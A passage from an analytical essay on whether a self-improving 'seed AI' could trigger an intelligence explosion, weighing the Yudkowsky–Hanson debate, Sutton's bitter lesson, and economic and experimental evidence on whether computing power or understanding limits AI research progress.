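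This is a convincing answer to the theorem. Yudkowsky relied on AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind had announced that October, to show that an AI could do without human culture. Human masters learn from centuries of recorded games and from older players. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself, and far surpassed them in three days.

However, AlphaGo Zero still needed content, which it produced easily by playing almost five million games against itself in those three days, more than any person could study in a lifetime. It could do this because the rules of Go are simple and a computer can tell who has won. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a more complicated game in which players can't see everything, started by imitating human games.

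Yudkowsky also cited a 1999 online match in which Kasparov beat thousands of people advised by four strong young players. He concluded that human brains combine poorly because they can exchange ideas only through slow speech, and that one good mind doesn't need a thousand times as much brainpower to beat a thousand others. This is a reasonable point about groups, but Kasparov had spent his life studying chess knowledge that other people had built up.

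In the AI Podcast interview clip *François Chollet*, Chollet says that systems can improve themselves, but that when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. His example is science, which he thinks has progressed steadily rather than exploded. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about the recent record of science but blamed human bureaucracy. He argued that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks, and that this is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially.

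Near the beginning of the reply, Yudkowsky makes a concession that may be its most important point for the seed AI argument. By 2017 he regarded recursive self-improvement as only one part of a broader question, how a mind's abilities grow with more resources and better design. He added that AlphaGo Zero had improved very quickly without anything he would "remotely consider" a seed AI, so his best example of design beating accumulated knowledge was a program that didn't understand its own design.

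### What language models show

Language models contradicted both men's views. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky had expected a seed AI to need a great deal of brilliant architectural design. The developers of language models used a fairly simple design, an enormous amount of text and a lot of hardware.

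The training text clearly matters. Companies train models like GPT-4 on a significant fraction of everything people have written, and they work hard to find the right mixture, including how much of it should be computer code. Google's report on its PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for work on data, more than it credits for architecture. Progress has also involved many small steps, as Hanson expected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways.

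But the design matters too. A program that only counted how often one word follows another could process the same text as a transformer, but it would never learn to write working software. Transformers learned law, chemistry and Python without a separate module for each.

An AI's capability depends on its knowledge and its design together, so it can't be divided into a share for each, but one may be easier to improve than the other. In 2008 the internet already held a vast amount of text, but no program could learn much from it. Better methods, and the computing power to run them, were scarcer than knowledge. Today the largest models have absorbed much of the good public text. To become more capable, an AI has to learn more from the same text, which is a matter of design, or get knowledge that nobody has written down. It can do the latter in Go, formal proof and much of programming by generating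 its own problems and checking its answers, but this works much less well in medicine or management.

The best current evidence for Yudkowsky's side is that models trained on so much knowledge can still perform poorly as employees. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) predicts superintelligence by 2030, but Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity. A model may be trained on every management book and still not learn, over several months, how one particular office works. More books are unlikely to fix that, but a better learning method might. Whoever finds one will need to understand how models learn. They may not need to understand any particular model's weights, so this would only partly support the bottleneck premise.

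### How Hanson and Yudkowsky score the debate

Yudkowsky thinks later AI results favored his view over Hanson's. In 2017 he wrote that AlphaGo Zero played better for discarding "the mighty human edifice of Go knowledge", and that this looked much more like his view than Hanson's. Hanson considered this very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. After GPT-3 appeared, Yudkowsky told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", since a simpler architecture had learned a wider range of things than even he had argued for.

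*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* looks for a clear prediction of this kind in the debate and finds none. It gives Hanson a slight lead overall, mostly for his views on sharing and computing power, but treats content versus architecture as too unclear to call. That seems fair, since language models depend on both, which gives each man some support.

Hanson has changed his position very little. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a 2023 post in which he still argues from economic history. He expects the economy to start doubling every few months within the next few centuries, after a transition of about ten years, and notes that innovations are usually tiny compared with the world economy. In a passage quoted in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, he adds that an AI that took off alone would have to be "extremely capable at managing its now-enormous internal coordination problems".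 He evidently expects a very large mind to struggle with these problems, as large companies do.

Hanson has said he would pay more attention to AI if a system talked to itself to guide and improve its work on useful tasks. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, have done this since 2024. But they don't settle the main dispute, because several companies had them within months of one another. To concede that dispute, Hanson would probably have to see one project pull far ahead in many fields at once because of a few insights that its rivals couldn't copy. Judging by METR's figures, Anthropic may be speeding up more than its rivals, but the gap is uncertain and far smaller than the one Yudkowsky predicted.

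Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that Hanson's side would now have to assume the world contains vital facts that are very hard to learn, even for a mind that covers centuries of human learning in three days. They would also have to assume that an AI could not absorb these facts quickly from people. He suggested writing these assumptions down and watching for evidence against them. Hanson's view would gain support if an AI that thoroughly understood its own learning methods and was free to redesign them still improved only as fast as new data and other projects' small refinements arrived. Nobody can run that test yet, because no AI understands itself that well.

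## Whether computing power and experiments are scarcer than understanding

An AI that needs knowledge nobody has written down has to get it by experiment, which takes hardware and time. Another objection to the bottleneck premise is therefore that a seed AI might understand its own design very well and still improve slowly, because it lacks computing power or can't tell which changes work until it tries them.

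Yudkowsky conceded much of this in the 1998 essay where he guessed that architecture was the Transcend Point. He wrote that reaching that point almost certainly requires a minimum amount of computing power, and that raw power may have "as much influence on the trajectory as all the complexities of architecture". He thought a superintelligence might be able to write a suitable program for a Mac Plus, a home computer from 1986, but doubted that any human or seed AI could. An AI short of power could sometimes get past a bottleneck by searching ten times as long instead of using ten times the power, but he thought this might fail if the AI was stuck for deep architectural reasons.

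He also wrote that changing the amount of computing power might put a bottleneck almost anywhere. This is hard to reconcile with the bottleneck premise, because if a shortage of hardware can stop an AI at nearly any level, there is no particular reason to expect the last obstacle to be a lack of understanding.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error), made the historical case for computing power in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation are ultimately the most effective, "by a large margin". Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay fixed, so they build their own knowledge of the problem into their programs. This helps for a while, but computation gets exponentially cheaper, and within a few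 years a simpler method that can use the extra power performs better.

Chess is Sutton's clearest example. Most computer chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov using massive search. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton's lesson counts heavily against the seed AI that Yudkowsky planned in 1998, with its hand-written module for each subject, but less against the bottleneck premise. The methods that lost relied on knowledge of chess or speech, not of how learning programs work, and somebody still had to invent the general methods that beat them. Sutton's reasoning also depends on a growing supply of computation. If the supply were constant, he wrote, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. A seed AI that improved itself over a few months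 on the machines it already had would be in roughly that position, and a better design would be almost its only way to improve.

### How far thought can replace hardware

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each needs the other. Cars and drivers are complements, since a taxi firm can't carry more passengers by hiring ten drivers for each car.

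Suppose a laboratory has enough hardware for ten experiments a week, and one experiment in ten finds an improvement, so it makes one improvement a week. AI then multiplies the laboratory's research effort by 100. The laboratory now produces 1,000 ideas a week, but its hardware stays the same.

If thought and hardware are good substitutes, the AI can use its extra thought to save hardware. It might design tests that need a tenth of the computing power, so that the laboratory can run 100 a week, and reject enough bad ideas beforehand that half of the tests succeed. The laboratory then makes 50 improvements a week. If thought and hardware are strict complements, every idea needs a full-sized test, and the AI cannot identify the good ideas by thinking, however long it spends. The laboratory tests ten of its 1,000 ideas and still makes one improvement a week.

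Most real cases lie somewhere between these. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines the problem with a standard formula from economics. Let *L* be research effort, *K* computing power and *Y* the pace of progress, each equal to 1 today. Then

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one input replaces the other. Economists often use the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. With *K* fixed at 1, the formula gives these speeds:

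| ρ | σ | 10 times the effort | 100 times | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

When ρ is below 0, progress has a maximum speed, even with unlimited effort from perfect researchers. But the rows differ little at first, so a doubling like the one METR estimated for Anthropic is compatible with all of them.

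One estimate for American manufacturing puts ρ at about −0.4, and estimates for the economy in general imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times today's speed. Davidson thinks AI research is less constrained, because the economic studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. He presents his own figures as judgements rather than measurements. He guesses that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that hardware would hardly slow the early stages of an acceleration but might well stop the later ones. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year.

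The formula doesn't account for AI researchers running on the same chips that a laboratory needs for its experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of millions of them. The chips running them would be unavailable for experiments. OpenAI is already making this trade-off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a report from the company that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

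### What the laboratories' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers in AI research. Computing has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying much more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. At that value, limited hardware would not necessarily stop AI research from accelerating.

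They then repeated the analysis, assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, and estimated σ at −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra research effort achieves nothing without more experiments.

The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about what a laboratory is buying. If computation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models come to need 100 times as much of it, an experiment at the frontier costs ten times as much as before. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. If they were buying computation, they were shifting towards something that had become cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. If they were buying frontier experiments, they were spending more on something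 that had become more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third as large as training computing at every company. This assumption in effect fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The optimistic estimate fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when they calculated computing prices in another way.

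Later figures from the research institute Epoch AI cast doubt on the one-third assumption. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the runs that produced their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI (roughly $500 million of about $5 billion in 2024), 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest of OpenAI's spending paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. If the one-third figure was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates of σ would not change, but nobody knows whether the ratio was steady.

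More recent work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental computing to future research. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, describe the evidence as mixed. They think software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether experiments must grow that much.

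Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about *r*, Forethought's measure of the returns to software research. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, above the threshold of 1 for an explosion. The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), whose appendix adds a correction. If computing accounts for about two-thirds of the research input and doesn't grow, extra thinking has only a third of the effect. An *r* of 1.2 becomes 0.4, and an *r* of 1.9 becomes about 0.63. Both are below 1, so progress would slow down even though the correction assumes a σ of exactly 1, which puts no ceiling on progress.

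Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain over a period when the company's models rose by 16 points, which is about 9% per point. The true gain per point is probably lower, though it seems to be rising.

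### Improvements that appear only at scale

Whether experiments must grow with the largest models depends on how well small tests reveal the important discoveries. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better methods made training roughly 20,000 times as efficient in about a decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where this gain came from.

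They trained small language models and removed or replaced one modern component at a time. Most components reduced the computing needed by less than half. Together, the changes they tested made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer. Even with generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, up to 29 million weights. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the advantage is 352-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed another 3.7-fold at that scale. Including all other changes, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic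 scale, 88% of it came from these two changes, whose benefits depend on scale.

The extrapolation is long and the exact multipliers are sensitive to small errors in the trend, but *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a similar split. In its experiments, three improvements that help models of any size together made a small version of GPT-2 about 3.5 times as efficient. Published estimates of the efficiency gain from the transformer, which helps most at large sizes, range from 10 to 50 times.

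If the biggest discoveries look modest in small tests, an AI with little hardware could find one and discard it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even reduce performance in small models but improve it in large ones.

However, their own experiment shows a way around this. They measured how the transformer's advantage grows with model size by comparing several models, all thousands of times smaller than GPT-4, and following the trend. An AI could do that too, but such trends can mislead. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan used a series of training runs to work out how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text. They recommended too little text, partly because many of their models were small. DeepMind corrected the advice two years later with its Chinchilla model, and Gundlach and colleagues credit this correction with a 3.7-fold gain.

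### Getting more from the same hardware

Davidson has a good historical argument that small experiments are enough. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell sharply. He argues that progress should have slowed if it depended on such experiments, but it didn't. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of the best chips, an enormous amount of computing power by the standards of a few years ago. Both points can be true if researchers don't need experiments at the frontier but do need experiments that grow along with it. In that case, a seed AI with fixed hardware would eventually run short of computing power.

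Better methods also free up hardware. If an AI halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments at that level. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* cites a long record of such savings. DeepSeek needed about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, while Meta used 31 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1.

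But these savings make frontier experiments cheaper only if companies keep training models of the same capability. Companies usually use a more efficient method to train a more capable model on the same budget, so the experiments have to match the new model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that new techniques cut the cost of reaching a given performance about tenfold, but adds that the total cost of development may not have fallen, because the experiments took more computing.

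An AI can also choose its experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. The AI under test read a research problem, such as how to train a small language model, and proposed experiments one after another. In every trial, the same second AI wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt had 40 hours on one chip. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each of the eight tasks set the standard.

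Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with results that imply it needs 2.3 times less computing power than the experts to reach the same score, though the margin of error is wide (1.15 to 4.37). This multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. In experiments of this kind, better thinking reduces the hardware needed.

Some of Jaffe and Sherburn's other results are less encouraging. The quality of the final solutions, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months. With the scoring method hidden on four of the tasks, as it often is in real research, the multiplier fell by about half. When they made one model think much longer between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient with its hardware, an increase small enough to be due to chance, and each attempt cost 53% more.

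The tasks were also designed to be small and quick to score. None of the 540 final solutions from AI systems contained a component new to the research literature. The human experts didn't invent one either, so this may reflect the tasks more than the models.

### Suggesting a test and predicting its result

An AI can run fewer experiments if it understands a system well enough to see what is worth trying, or well enough to know what will happen. The bottleneck premise requires the second, more demanding level of understanding.

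In a laboratory with 1,000 ideas, 100 of them good, and hardware for ten full-sized tests a week, testing ideas at random would yield about one improvement a week. An AI that only suggests tests could raise that to ten at most, however deep its insight, because every improvement still takes a test. An AI that could predict results would go through all 1,000 ideas, adopt the 100 good ones and use the hardware for an occasional check.

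An AI's predictions would have to be extremely accurate to replace experiments. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas are good, and the AI judges nine out of ten correctly. It approves 90 of the good ideas, but also 90 of the 900 bad ones. Half of the approved changes are then mistakes, so the AI still has to test them, and its predictions only help it choose what to test. With ten tests a week, it makes about five improvements.

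The effects of some changes can already be predicted nearly perfectly. The Gödel machine in the toy case could prove that its faster adding routine was worth installing. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a transformer needs. It shows little benefit in a small model, where memory isn't scarce, but anyone can calculate how much memory it would save in a large model without training one. Nobody can yet do the same for a change to the training code that is meant to make a model smarter, because its effect depends on the weights that training produces.

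Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction directly by giving models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier results from the same attempt, and asking what score each experiment would get. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21, because training is partly random. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. If the trend since late 2023 continues, they will not close 90% of it until around October 2030.

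This scale isn't directly comparable with the one for choosing experiments, and progress could speed up. Still, AI systems seem to be learning what to test much faster than they are learning to do without tests. If so, hardware is scarce partly because understanding is limited. Much of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing outside its final runs in 2024 paid for answers that nobody could work out in advance.

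Even perfect foresight would not remove the need for hardware. If OpenAI had known the result of every experiment beforehand, it could have spent the whole $5 billion on final runs and made them ten times as large, but this would have been a one-time gain. The runs would still have taken months, a delay that Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to avoid by editing its own code.
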